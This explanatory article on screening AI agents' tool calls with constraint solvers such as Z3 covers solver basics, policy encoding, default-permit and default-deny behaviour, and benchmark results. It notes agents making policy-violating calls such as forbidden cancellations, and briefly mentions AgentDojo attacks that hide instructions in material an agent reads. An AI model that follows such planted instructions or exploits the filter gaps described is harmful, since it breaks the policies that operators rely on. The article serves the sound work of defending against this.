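# Filtering AI actions with constraint solvers such as Z3: how it is done and where it fails

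## How a constraint solver filters actions

A constraint solver is a program that takes a list of conditions and either finds values that meet all of them or shows that no such values exist. Programmers have used solvers for decades to check software and hardware, and researchers have more recently begun using them to screen an AI system's actions before it takes them. The system proposes an action, the solver compares it with rules written in logic, and the surrounding software blocks the action if it cannot satisfy them. The component that does this is called an action filter. The part of the system that ranks the remaining actions and picks one is called the chooser, and it may be a language model, a planner or a learned policy.

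Such filters are usually considered for three kinds of system. A tool-calling agent is a language model that acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function with particular arguments, for example to cancel a booking or send a payment. A reinforcement-learning agent learns from rewards which action to take in each situation, and researchers in that field call a filter built from a formal safety rule a shield. An automated vehicle has a planner that proposes manoeuvres, such as a lane change at a certain speed, which a filter can check against traffic rules and safe distances.

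Tool-calling agents need a filter because some tools run any call with well-formed arguments, even if company policy forbids the change. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes this problem in τ-bench and τ²-bench, two test suites in which agents serve simulated customers. If an agent cancels a non-refundable reservation, the cancellation goes through without an error message. The policy exists only as a document that the model is instructed to follow. In the airline part of τ²-bench, that document warns twice that the booking interface does not check the cancellation rules. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) closes this gap with a gate in front of every call that changes data.

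### Boolean satisfiability

The simplest problems for a solver contain only statements that are true or false. Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether each statement in a formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. If so, the formula is satisfiable.

Take a shop with three rules. A refund needs a verified identity or a manager's approval. A manager's approval needs a logged ticket. A logged ticket needs a verified identity. With R for the refund, V for the verified identity, M for the manager's approval and T for the ticket, the rules become

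(¬R ∨ V ∨ M) ∧ (¬M ∨ T) ∧ (¬T ∨ V)

where ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Each bracket is a clause, a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold. Four statements allow only sixteen combinations, so a computer could try them all. But the number doubles with every further statement, and thirty statements already allow more than a billion.

Most solvers avoid trying every combination of values by using DPLL, a search method from the early 1960s named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. Its three operations are decide, propagate and backtrack. Suppose an agent proposes a refund, so R is true. No clause forces another value yet, so the solver decides, guessing that V is false. It then propagates the consequences. The first clause can now hold only if M is true, and the second clause then makes T true. The third clause requires T to be false or V to be true, so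 it fails. Because of this conflict, the solver backtracks to its guess and tries V true instead, and every clause holds. If the solver reaches a conflict with no guess left to undo, the formula is unsatisfiable.

Modern solvers also learn from conflicts. Here the solver derives a new clause from the failed branch, ¬R ∨ V, which means that a refund requires a verified identity. None of the three rules contains that requirement, but together they imply it. A person reading them one at a time could easily think that a manager's approval was enough.

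SAT is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every formula. Formulas that arise in practice are often much easier to solve than the worst case. De Moura and Bjørner (2011) reported in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* that SAT procedures could already check formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables.

### What an SMT solver adds

Rules for AI systems usually mention amounts, dates, distances or pieces of text, which are awkward to express using only true and false. A solver for "satisfiability modulo theories", or SMT, accepts formulas that contain them directly. A theory fixes the meaning of a group of symbols, such as + and ≤ in the theory of arithmetic. Other common theories cover text strings, arrays, and bit-vectors, which are numbers stored in a fixed number of binary digits.

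The solver divides the labour between a SAT search and a specialist procedure for each theory. De Moura and Bjørner illustrate this with a small formula about a number a:

¬(a ≥ 3) ∧ (a ≥ 3 ∨ a ≥ 5)

The solver first replaces a ≥ 3 with the Boolean variable p₁ and a ≥ 5 with p₂, which gives ¬p₁ ∧ (p₁ ∨ p₂). The SAT search finds an assignment that satisfies this formula, with p₁ false and p₂ true. The arithmetic procedure translates the assignment back and rejects it, because a would have to be below 3 and at least 5. It then returns the clause p₁ ∨ ¬p₂, which means that a number of at least 5 is also at least 3. With this clause added, the SAT search finds no satisfying assignment, so the original formula is unsatisfiable. The exchange always ends, because a formula contains finitely many arithmetic statements and so allows only finitely many such clauses.

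Current SMT solvers call specialized procedures, such as the one for arithmetic, during the search, because waiting for a complete assignment wastes effort. *Z3 Internals (Draft)*, by Bjørner, Eisenhofer and colleagues, illustrates this with the formula (x > 0 ∨ y > 0) ∧ x + y < 0. Z3 first records that x + y < 0, because the formula requires it. It then tries x > 0. The arithmetic procedure deduces that y cannot also be positive, so the search skips the branch where both are positive.

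The choice of theory can decide whether a solver finds a fault. De Moura and Bjørner discuss a search program that adds two positions in a list to find the midpoint. With 32-bit signed integers, 2³⁰ + 2³⁰ overflows and gives a negative number, so the program can read outside the list. A solver that uses bit-vectors finds this error, but one that uses integers of unlimited size cannot represent it. A filter can miss errors in the same way if its arithmetic differs from that of the tool that carries out the action.

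### Where Z3 came from

SMT solvers existed before they had that name. Interactive theorem provers, which help people write formal proofs, have used such procedures since the late 1970s to settle routine steps. Nikolaj Bjørner and Leonardo de Moura began work on Z3 at Microsoft Research in 2006. In Microsoft Research's *The inner magic behind the Z3 theorem prover*, they recall having two uses in mind. The first was program verification, where a tool asserts the opposite of what a programmer wants to guarantee. If the solver finds this unsatisfiable, the guarantee holds for every input the formula covers. The second was dynamic symbolic execution, which records the conditions a program meets along one path and has the solver find an input that leads down a different path, often to a bug.

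The first version of Z3 came out in 2007. Slides from Microsoft Research (2016) list its first users as Spec# with its back end Boogie, for verification, and the testing tools SAGE and Pex. The solver did the logical search, but people still had to state what correct behaviour was. Microsoft put the work of verifying its Hyper-Visor, an operating-system layer of about 100,000 lines, at around 60 programmer years.

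Some later uses of solvers are close to action filtering. In the Stanford lecture *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, Barrett (2026) describes Zelkova, which turns cloud access policies into formulas for Z3 and a second solver, cvc5. One such policy lets anyone fetch files from a certain folder if the request comes from a given private network and concerns names that start with a given prefix. A rule for an AI agent has much the same form, since it states who may do what, with which arguments and under which conditions. Solvers have also become faster. Barrett reports that of 3,100 benchmark problems unsolved in 2010, all but 200 have been solved, more than 2,000 of them in under a second.

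### The three answers

An SMT solver gives one of three answers: satisfiable, unsatisfiable or unknown. Z3 prints them as `sat`, `unsat` and `unknown`.

When the solver answers "satisfiable", it can also return a model, a set of example values that meets every condition. Suppose an agent may split the 120 euros owed to a customer between cash and a voucher, with at most 100 euros in cash and 50 as a voucher. Z3 might return 70 in cash and 50 as a voucher, or 100 and 20, because a plain satisfiability check accepts any solution and doesn't rank them. The solver also chooses values for facts that nobody supplied. If a rule requires a verified identity and the filter has no record of whether identity was checked, the model may contain "verified = true". Such an answer shows only that the action could be legal.

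An "unsatisfiable" result is stronger because it means that no values meet the conditions. If the voucher limit in the example drops to 10 euros, the customer can receive at most 110, and no split works. The solver can then supply an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the conditions that already contradict one another. Here it contains the cash limit, the voucher limit and the total of 120, and it would leave out most or all unrelated rules, such as those about baggage or opening hours. The cvc5 tutorial page *SMT Solver Outputs* notes that cores need not be minimal, although solvers try to keep them small.

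A filter can build an explanation of a refusal from the core. As Bjørner (2025) explains in *Programming Z3*, the core contains only conditions that the programmer has marked for tracking, so an unmarked rule can cause a refusal without appearing in the explanation. If the core does not include the proposed action, the rules and the recorded facts already contradict each other without it, and the filter will refuse every action until somebody repairs them.

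"Unknown" means that the solver could not decide. According to cvc5's documentation, this commonly happens because the solver reached a time or memory limit, or because its method is incomplete for that type of formula, as can be the case with statements about "all" objects of some kind. The filter then needs its own fallback for deciding whether to allow the action.

### From solver to filter

A filter keeps the actions that are consistent with the rules and the current state, and the chooser then takes the best of those kept. In symbols, let A be the set of candidate actions, R the rules, S the known facts about the situation, and D(a) a formula that describes action a. The filter computes

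K = {a ∈ A : R ∧ S ∧ D(a) is satisfiable}

and the chooser picks the member of K with the highest score. The scores play no part in the first step, and the rules need play no part in the second.

Consider an agent that can refund 0, 80 or 200 euros to an unhappy customer. It scores these options 2, 6 and 9, perhaps according to how satisfied the customer is likely to be. Company policy caps refunds at 100 euros. In Z3's input language the check looks like this, with the solver's answers after the semicolons:

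```
(set-option :produce-unsat-cores true)
(declare-const refund Int)
(assert (! (<= refund 100) :named cap))

(push)
(assert (! (= refund 200) :named proposal))
(check-sat)          ; unsat
(get-unsat-core)     ; cap, proposal
(pop)

(push)
(assert (= refund 80))
(check-sat)          ; sat
(pop)
```

The script declares an integer called `refund` and asserts the cap. The `push` command opens a temporary scope, and `pop` discards everything added since, so the script can test each proposal separately while keeping the cap in place. The 200-euro refund contradicts the cap, so the solver rejects it. The refunds of 0 and 80 euros both satisfy the cap, and the chooser picks 80 because it has the higher score.

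In practice the chooser often proposes one action at a time and the filter accepts or denies it. *VIGIL* (2026), a prototype for language-model agents, pauses a tool call before it takes effect and checks the rules with Z3. If the call violates a rule, VIGIL denies it and reports which rule failed. There is nothing to undo because the call never ran. VIGIL checks each rule separately, which makes the fault easy to locate. When every value is known, separate checks catch every violation, because an action that breaks the rules as a whole must break at least one of them. When some values are still open, separate checks can miss a conflict between rules. In the voucher example, each limit can be satisfied on its own, and the contradiction appears only when the solver checks all the conditions together.

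The refund cap doesn't need a solver, since one line of ordinary code, `refund <= 100`, would do the same check faster. A solver becomes useful when rules interact or when some values are still unknown. *Soteria* (2026) has to handle unknown values because it checks an agent's entire plan before the first step runs. For example, a plan to cancel a reservation may begin by looking up the reservation and computing how many hours remain. An ordinary comparison would need that number, which isn't known until the plan runs. The verifier instead tests whether what each tool guarantees about its output is enough to make the later cancellation call valid.

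A solver also checks only what is written into its formulas. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which uses a language model as the checker rather than a solver, grants that solver-based enforcement is sound for the rules a solver can represent. But the paper finds that a substantial share of airline policy concerns the conversation, such as whether the user explicitly confirmed a booking, which the arguments of a booking call do not show.

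### Hard rules and penalties

The cap in the example is a hard rule, so no benefit, however large, can justify an exception. Many AI systems instead treat limits as soft rules, with a penalty for breaking them. For example, the designer could remove the filter and subtract 2 points from the score of any refund above 100 euros.

| Refund in euros | Score | With the cap as a hard rule | With a penalty of 2 |
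|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | kept | 2 |
| 80 | 6 | kept and chosen | 6 |
| 200 | 9 | removed | 7, chosen |

The 200-euro refund now scores 7, higher than the 80-euro refund, so the agent pays out twice what the policy allows. The system is working as designed, because the designer set a penalty for exceeding the cap and the benefit of the larger refund was greater than that penalty.

Raising the penalty above 3 would restore the 80-euro refund here, but that threshold depends on the gap between two scores, not on the cap. If a more desperate customer raised the score of the 200-euro refund from 9 to 15, the penalty would have to exceed 9. This dependence matters most when the scores come from a learned model, whose designer may not know how high they can go, or when a customer can influence them by pleading. Under a hard rule, pleading may change the ranking of the permitted refunds, but it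 cannot make the filter allow the 200-euro refund as long as the filter's facts come from a source the customer cannot influence.

If the scores have a known range, a large enough penalty works almost like a filter. When every score is between 0 and 10, a penalty of 11 ranks every forbidden refund below every permitted one, so the agent behaves exactly as if it had a filter, provided that at least one action is permitted. If the only option is a forbidden refund of 200 euros, an agent with a penalty will pay it however large the penalty is, because it has no alternative. A filter would remove that refund and leave the agent with no options, so the designer has to provide a fallback, such as handing the case to a person.

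Z3 accepts ordinary assertions as hard rules and weighted ones as soft rules, so whoever writes the filter has to choose between them. The refund cap could reasonably be either. If staff routinely pay 105 euros to a customer who is owed 105, the cap was never a hard rule, and a filter that enforces it as one will refuse refunds that the company would want to pay. If the cap exists because an agent once gave away thousands, it should be a hard rule rather than a penalty.

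## Writing the rules and choosing the question for the solver

The refund cap needed only one number and one comparison. A rule about cancelling a flight depends on when the customer booked, whether the airline has cancelled the flight, and whether the customer bought insurance. Before a solver can check a cancellation, someone has to name these facts, give each a type, and state how they affect the decision. That person must also choose what to ask the solver, because the same rules can allow or block a call depending on the question.

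### Variables, types and conditions

In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) built a Z3 filter for the airline part of τ²-bench, which has 13 tools and a policy of 1,242 words. Their encoding has variables for the facts the agent can observe, the arguments of its tool calls, and decisions such as whether a cancellation is allowed. Types represent categories such as membership tiers, and assertions connect all of these.

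For each tool they also wrote a validation schema. This lists the variables that need a value before the filter can judge a call, and names the decision variable that settles the matter. A simplified schema for a cancellation tool might list these values:

| Variable | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `hours` | decimal number | time since the customer booked |
| `airline_cancelled` | true or false | the airline has cancelled the flight |
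| `insured` | true or false | the customer bought travel insurance |
| `confirmed` | true or false | the customer has confirmed the cancellation |

The decision variable is `allowed`, which is true if the agent may cancel.

A badly chosen type can cause errors even when the rule is right. If `hours` were a whole number and the surrounding program rounded down, a booking made 24 hours and 50 minutes ago would count as 24 hours old and pass a 24-hour limit. Categories can also cause errors. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, which documents an Amazon service for checking text against encoded rules, gives the example of a customer type that is either "veteran" or "teacher". Using two true-or-false variables avoids the contradiction that a single variable would produce for someone who is both.

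AWS also advises writing most rules in if-then form and warns against asserting a decision without a condition. A line that contains only `eligibleForParentalLeave` makes every employee eligible, so any input that describes an ineligible employee contradicts the rules. Unconditional assertions are still useful for excluding impossible values, such as a negative account balance.

The designer must also decide what happens to tools without rules. In the filter that Winston and colleagues built, tools that are always allowed have an empty schema and skip the check. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which uses a policy written in the proof language Lean, is stricter and stops calls whose effect it cannot determine, such as shell commands. In the first design, an empty schema should be a deliberate entry, because if a missing schema has the same effect, a newly added tool will run unchecked.

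An encoding can be short. The one *Soteria* used for the τ²-bench airline policy has 24 formulas and took a few hours to produce, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the generated output.

### The 24-hour rule

Take the rule that a customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking. The obvious way to write it is "if the booking is at most 24 hours old, then cancellation is allowed". In Z3's input language, `=>` means "if … then" and comes before its two parts:

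```
(declare-const hours Real)
(declare-const allowed Bool)
(assert (>= hours 0.0))
(assert (=> (<= hours 24.0) allowed))   ; the rule

(push)
(assert (= hours 30.0))                 ; the fact
(assert allowed)                        ; could it be allowed?
(check-sat)                             ; sat
(pop)
```

The filter lets the cancellation through even though the booking is 30 hours old, because the solver returns "satisfiable". An if-then statement is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false. At 30 hours the condition is false, so the rule holds whether `allowed` is true or false, and the solver can set `allowed` to true. The encoding has a rule for when a cancellation is allowed but no rule that forbids one.

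People rarely notice the gap in English because they take "you may cancel within 24 hours" to mean that you may not cancel afterwards. The solver works only from the formula, so it does not add that restriction. Winston and colleagues found this error in an automatically generated encoding.

The repair is to write "allowed if and only if the booking is at most 24 hours old". For true-or-false values, this is an equality:

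```
(assert (= allowed (<= hours 24.0)))
```

At 30 hours the right-hand side is false, so `allowed` must be false too. Asserting `allowed` now gives "unsatisfiable", so the filter blocks the call.

But "if and only if" also closes the list of reasons for which a customer may cancel. The airline policy in τ-bench, which Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, quote, has more than one. A customer may cancel within 24 hours or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, economy and basic economy passengers need travel insurance. In every case the customer must explicitly confirm. The repaired rule would refuse a customer whose flight the airline cancelled after three days. For an economy ticket, a better version collects all the reasons in one definition:

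```
(assert (= allowed
  (and confirmed
       (or (<= hours 24.0) airline_cancelled insured))))
```

Anyone who adds a reason later has to put it inside this definition, because a separate if-then rule would contradict the definition in exactly the cases the reason was meant to cover.

### Compliance and proof

The script above asks whether the cancellation could be allowed, given the rules and the known facts. This is the compliance question, and the filter permits the call if the answer is "satisfiable". A filter can instead ask whether the cancellation must be allowed, which is the proof question. It does so by asserting the rules, the facts and "not allowed":

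```
(push)
(assert (= hours 30.0))
(assert (not allowed))                  ; could it be forbidden?
(check-sat)                             ; sat, so block
(pop)
```

If the solver finds this combination unsatisfiable, no values of the unknown variables make the cancellation forbidden, so the filter permits it. Program verification works the same way.

Even the original if-then rule gives the right result with the proof question. At 30 hours, the solver can make `allowed` false, so the filter blocks the call. At 10 hours, the rule forces `allowed` to be true, so "not allowed" is unsatisfiable and the filter lets the call through. The table below compares both questions for three ways of writing the 24-hour rule.

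| Rule | Question | 10 hours old | 30 hours old | Booking time missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If at most 24 hours, then allowed | compliance | permit | permit (wrong) | permit |
| If at most 24 hours, then allowed | proof | permit | block | block |
| If over 24 hours, then not allowed | compliance | permit | block | permit |
| If over 24 hours, then not allowed | proof | block (wrong) | block | block |
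| Allowed if and only if at most 24 hours | compliance | permit | block | permit |
| Allowed if and only if at most 24 hours | proof | permit | block | block |

Rules that grant permission suit the proof question, and rules that forbid actions suit the compliance question. Both wrong entries come from pairing rules with the wrong question. Someone who inherits a set of if-then permissions, perhaps from a list of customer entitlements, can therefore avoid the 24-hour error by changing the question instead of the rules.

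Peer and Stabinger (2025), in *ATA*, use this combination to decide insurance claims. Their rules lead from conditions to a conclusion such as "this person is covered". For each claim, the system asserts the facts together with "not covered" and approves the claim if the solver finds them unsatisfiable. The unsatisfiable core contains the rules and facts that establish cover, so it explains an approval rather than a refusal. Peer and Stabinger suggest using the core to decide which approvals a person should review, such as those whose proof depends on a serious injury.

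### When the booking time is missing

In the last column of the table, the result depends only on the question. Suppose the filter has no record of when the customer booked. Under the compliance question, the solver can choose any booking time, so it picks one within the last 24 hours and the call goes through. Under the proof question, it can pick a booking time 25 hours ago, for which `allowed` can be false, so the filter blocks the call. When the rules and facts leave open whether a call is allowed, the compliance question therefore gives default permit and the proof question gives default deny.

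This works only if the program leaves the missing value open. If it fills an empty field with zero before calling the solver, the booking looks brand new and the cancellation passes under both questions. Obtaining trustworthy values is a separate problem, but a filter should at least leave unknown values out of what it asserts.

The same choice arises in filters without a solver. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiles written policies into prohibitions, which block a call while a condition holds, and preconditions, which block it until one holds. If the relevant fact is missing, a prohibition lets the call pass and a precondition stops it. The compiler therefore favours preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

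Sometimes a fact is missing because the rule looks for it in the wrong place. Yu and colleagues also tested their system on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. In the workplace-chat tasks, one prohibition checked an argument called `recipient`, but the tool it guarded had no such argument, so the rule never applied. The researchers replaced it with a broader rule that checks any argument naming a target. Successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 to none. However, the agent's success rate without any attack also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%, because many legitimate tasks require it to act on targets it finds by reading.

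Default deny can also block the call that would supply the missing fact. The language model in *NOMOS* turned a clause about authenticating the user at the start of a conversation into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookups that perform it. The *NOMOS* compiler catches such rules by comparing the tools a rule blocks with those that can satisfy its condition.

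Default deny is usually better for actions that are hard to undo, such as a cancellation or a payment. Wrongly permitting a flight lookup does little harm, and a filter that keeps blocking lookups because it lacks facts is mostly a nuisance. The designer can choose separately for each tool, for instance by adding the question for the solver to the tool's schema.

### The four results of asking both questions

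A filter can ask both questions about every call. That costs a second solver run but distinguishes cases that either question alone would merge.

| Rules, facts and "allowed" | Rules, facts and "not allowed" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| satisfiable | unsatisfiable | must be allowed |
| unsatisfiable | satisfiable | must be refused |
| satisfiable | satisfiable | undetermined |
| unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | contradictory |

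*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four categories to train language models that reason with Z3. It adds a fifth, "unresolved", for timeouts, faulty scripts and the answer "unknown".

The contradictory case is the most dangerous for a filter that asks only one question. For example, one person might write "allowed if and only if the booking is at most 24 hours old", and a colleague, instead of extending that definition, might add "allowed if and only if the airline cancelled the flight". A customer then asks to cancel a 10-hour-old booking for a flight that the airline has not cancelled. The first rule makes `allowed` true and the second makes it false, so no values satisfy the rules and facts together.

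Adding another condition cannot make the formula satisfiable, so the solver correctly answers "unsatisfiable" whichever question the filter asks. The filter then blocks everything if it asks the compliance question, but permits everything if it asks the proof question, where "unsatisfiable" means "permit". In the second case, default deny has become default permit, and if all the company's rules are in one formula, the filter will even approve a million-euro refund for this customer, because the formula is still unsatisfiable after "the refund is not allowed" is added.

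For this reason, Ganguly and colleagues count a claim as proved only if the rules and facts are satisfiable on their own and become unsatisfiable when the claim's negation is added. A filter that uses the proof question must also check first that the rules and facts are satisfiable. The decision rule in *ATA*, as stated, omits this check, so a claim whose facts contradict the rules would count as covered. Peer and Stabinger note that claims often contain inconsistencies.

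The filter has to check the rules for consistency on every call, not just once before the system goes into use. The two cancellation rules above conflict only with certain facts. They are consistent for a 10-hour-old booking on a flight the airline has cancelled, so a solver given only the rules returns "satisfiable". Some conflicts have to be resolved by giving one rule priority over another, but this one needs only a single definition.

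An undetermined result usually means that a fact is missing. The two satisfiable answers come with example values, and comparing them can show which fact matters. If the booking time is missing, the cancellation might be allowed with `hours` at 3 in one model and forbidden with `hours` at 25 in the other. The agent should then look up the booking time before it tries again.

*FinVerify* (2026), a framework for checking the claims of financial agents, accepts a claim only if every required check passes, rejects it only if a check proves a violation, and otherwise abstains, including when no check applies. Distinguishing rejection from abstention is useful even when the filter stops the action in both cases, because a customer who is told that the booking date is missing can supply it, but will give up if told that the policy forbids the request.

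### The findings of Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks apply this scheme to text. The service translates a chatbot's answer into premises, which describe the situation, and a claim. It then has an SMT solver compare both with a set of encoded rules. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, give the logical condition behind each finding. If the claim is "this customer may cancel", the findings correspond to the four results as follows:

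| Finding | Condition | Result | AWS's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | rules and premises imply the claim | must be allowed | send the answer |
| Invalid | rules and premises imply the opposite | must be refused | rewrite or block the answer |
| Satisfiable | they imply neither | undetermined | add the missing conditions, ask the user or include a caveat |
| Impossible | the premises contradict the rules | contradictory | check the input, then the rules |

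If the chatbot instead claims that the customer may not cancel, Valid and Invalid are swapped, so Valid means the agent must refuse. An application that uses the findings to control actions therefore has to read both the claim and the verdict.

The service tests for Impossible before it tests for Invalid or Valid, because contradictory premises would meet the conditions for both. It returns one of three other findings, without a verdict on the claim, when the translations disagree, when it cannot translate the text into the policy's variables, or when the input is too large or complex.

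According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks run in "detect mode only". They return findings, and the application decides whether to block anything, so whoever writes the application chooses between default permit and default deny. The choice matters when the finding is Satisfiable. One of AWS's sample rules makes full-time employees eligible for parental leave if they have worked for more than 12 months, which is an if-then permission like the first version of the 24-hour rule. For someone with 6 months of service, this rule implies neither that they are eligible nor that they are not, so the claim "you are eligible" comes out as Satisfiable, not Invalid. An application that blocks only Invalid answers would tell this employee that they can take leave.

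Accepting only answers that the service marks Valid avoids the error but rejects many correct answers. On a set of policy questions, An and colleagues found that the service in its strictest setting marked 169 of 1,131 valid answers Valid and wrongly passed 10 of 558 others. Part of the loss comes from requiring three translations of the text to agree. With a single translation, the service recognised 317 valid answers and wrongly passed 27 of the others, so accepting only Valid results would still have rejected almost three quarters of the valid answers.

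A Valid finding also covers only what the variables capture. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which might pass if no variable records whether the note is genuine.

### When ordinary code is enough

Once the filter has all four values in the cancellation schema, nothing remains for a solver to search for. The definition fixes `allowed`, the compliance and proof questions agree, and one line of Python gives the same result:

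```
def may_cancel(hours, airline_cancelled, insured, confirmed):
    return confirmed and (hours <= 24 or airline_cancelled or insured)
```

Guard code is an ordinary function that runs before a tool and determines whether the call may proceed. Companies have written such checks for decades, and recent systems use language models to produce them from policy documents. Zwerdling and colleagues, at IBM Research, generate one guard for each tool. The guard can read the arguments of the call and the conversation so far, and can query other tools, such as to check that a flight still has enough seats. They tested the guards on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. With the guards, the agent's average success rate rose from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the share of tasks in which it succeeded on all ten attempts rose from 22.7% to 50.0%.

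Other filters without a run-time solver have also worked well on the airline tasks. The gate in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* applies fixed rules to the current database. It refused 33 calls, including 14 cancellations that the policy did not permit, and the agent's success rate rose by 15 percentage points. *NOMOS* makes its decisions in microseconds, and with it the share of data-changing calls that broke the encoded clauses fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. For policies of this kind, a run-time solver seems hard to justify by results alone.

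A solver can still help before the agent runs. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes guard code and the conditions that must hold before and after it runs. Nagini, a verifier for Python, then tries to prove that the code meets these conditions for every input they cover. Nagini builds on a verification system that relies on Z3, and this solving finishes before the agent proposes any action. At run time, a language model reads the guard's arguments from the agent's data, and the guard runs as ordinary code. The proof does not cover whether those arguments are right, so a correct guard can still approve a forbidden action if the model misreads a date, for example. *PolicyLLM* similarly uses Z3 to validate the rules in advance and decision graphs to enforce them.

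Solvers are most useful before deployment, when nobody knows which bookings will come in, because a solver can cover all of them at once. Suppose a programmer shortens the cancellation rule and asks the solver for a booking on which the old and new versions disagree. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the versions agree on every booking. A hundred passed tests would show this for only a hundred bookings. *MANTRA* (2026) extends this kind of search to sequences of tool calls, using Z3 to look for any sequence up to a set length that passes a benchmark's compliance checks but conflicts with its model of how the tools behave.

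At run time, the case for a solver is strongest when values are missing. The Python function above fails with an error if a confirmed customer's `hours` is empty, even if the airline has cancelled the flight and the booking time no longer matters. Changing the order of the conditions would fix that case, but not every case is so simple. A programmer who follows the policy's word "otherwise" closely might write

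hours ≤ 24 ∨ (hours > 24 ∧ insured)

A rule might allow cancellation when "hours ≤ 24 ∨ (hours > 24 ∧ insured)" is true, where "hours" is the time since booking. If the customer is insured but the booking time is unknown, code that evaluates each half separately gets no verdict because both halves are unknown. A solver finds that the cancellation is allowed, because an insured customer may cancel whether the booking is at most 24 hours old or older. A person could simplify the formula to "hours ≤ 24 ∨ insured" and get the same answer from ordinary code, but such simplifications are easy to miss when dozens of rules refer to one another.

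A solver can also find a permitted alternative, unlike a guard that only answers yes or no. An and colleagues describe a park whose low-season entry fee is 37.50 dollars. Seniors get 40% off but pay a 10-dollar processing fee, and a 10% tax applies at the end. A senior with 35.40 dollars asks whether that is enough. The direct calculation gives 35.75 dollars, so a chatbot answers no. But the park also sells credit at 60 cents per dollar, in steps of 5 credits. Visitors may pay up to half the fee in credit, but their discount then drops to 25%. The solver finds that 15 credits, bought for 9 dollars, bring the total down to 35.34 dollars, which the senior can afford.

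An action filter can use the same method after it blocks a call. If an agent proposes a refund of 200 euros and the cap is 100, the filter can replace the amount with a variable and send the compliance question to the solver again. The solver then returns an amount that the agent may pay. That amount could be zero, so the filter should also add a constraint that the refund be at least, say, 50 euros.

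## Translating a written policy into constraints

A company that wants an action filter usually starts with a policy document written for staff or customers. The 24-hour rule was only one sentence, yet its obvious encoding was wrong. A full policy has dozens of such sentences, and many of them refer to one another or leave conditions unstated. Translation limits the whole method because the filter cannot enforce a clause that the encoding leaves out, however good the solver is.

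Someone who translates a policy by hand first sets aside the clauses that have nothing to do with tool calls, such as those about tone. For the rest, they name the facts, write the conditions and settle whatever the English leaves open. An and colleagues give an example from Ryanair's refund policy, under which passengers may be entitled to a refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours. The sentence doesn't make clear whether this includes passengers who wait and then take the flight. The translator has to choose between two encodings:

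```
; reading 1: the delay is enough
(assert (= refund_due (>= delay 5.0)))

; reading 2: only for passengers who did not fly
(assert (= refund_due (and (>= delay 5.0) (not travelled))))
```

The two readings give different results for a passenger who flew six hours late. A solver can find this case, but only the airline knows which reading it meant. Vague words such as "reasonable" are even harder to translate because they can't be reduced to a choice between two formulas.

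### Four attempts at one airline policy

Language models can write much of the encoding, and Winston and colleagues describe how well this worked for the airline policy in τ²-bench. Their main question was whether a solver-based filter helps once a good encoding exists, and they tried four methods to get one.

The first attempt used Proof of Thought, an existing framework in which a language model writes the solver script directly. The scripts were unusable because they contained syntax errors, undefined symbols and incomplete rules.

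In the second attempt, the researchers gave Z3's error messages to the model so it could revise its script. The revised scripts ran, and the model did better writing Python code for Z3 than using the solver's own input language. But the scripts were only 50 to 60 lines long and left out many essential rules. Error messages do little to fix this, because Z3 can report an undefined variable but can't detect a missing rule. If a filter uses the compliance question, the omissions also make it more permissive, because more actions can satisfy a smaller set of rules.

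The third attempt used Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks and produced an encoding of about 600 lines. A language model acting as judge estimated that it covered around 95% of the policy, but many of the rules were too loose. The 24-hour rule, for example, became a one-way permission. A coverage score can miss this kind of error because a clause can count as covered even when the rule that encodes it is too weak to enforce it.

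In the end the researchers kept Amazon's service, added instructions that emphasized writing tight rules, and repaired the result by hand. They defined missing variables, converted timestamps so that the solver could compare them, and simplified declarations. They then ran the benchmark to find rules that were still too loose and fixed the if-then statements that had let bad calls through.

That last step matters for the results because the researchers measured the filter on the same benchmark. They describe no separate set of tasks, so new customers might run into loose rules that these 50 tasks never touched. *Soteria* also reports that wrongly encoded rules were corrected and missing ones added during an audit of its results. The "few hours" its encoding took may therefore understate the work needed for a policy without a benchmark to reveal mistakes.

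### What the filter changed

In the experiment, GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the airline's agent, with four trials of each task. Before each tool call ran, GPT-4o extracted the values used in the rules from the conversation and the call's arguments. Z3 then checked whether the call complied with the policy. If Z3 blocked the call, the agent received the unsatisfiable core as an explanation and could revise its plan up to three times before control returned to the user.

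The filter cut invalid calls from about half of the agent's write calls (calls that change data) to 29%. The agent also made fewer valid write calls with the filter, a loss that Winston and colleagues call slight.

The filtered agent's overall success rate was only slightly higher, even though it made fewer correct calls. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes the benchmark as including some tasks that require the agent to refuse a request and others that require it to make the right change. A filter that blocks too much could help the agent pass some of the refusal tasks and make it fail some of the others. Winston and colleagues do not report the two kinds of task separately, so this is only a possible explanation.

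The clearer gain was in consistency. τ²-bench measures the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. An agent that solves the same half of the tasks every time scores 50% for every k, while one with an even chance on every task scores 50% for one attempt but only about 6% for four. As k rose from one to four, success fell by 40% without the filter and by 26% with it. If these are relative declines, an agent that starts at 50% would end at 30% without the filter and 37% with it. A plausible reason is that a model can apply a clause in one conversation and miss it in the next, whereas the encoding always contains it.

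### The remaining 29%

Although the filter is meant to enforce the policy, 29% of write calls were still invalid. The paper does not break these calls down by cause, but its set-up means they could have several causes.

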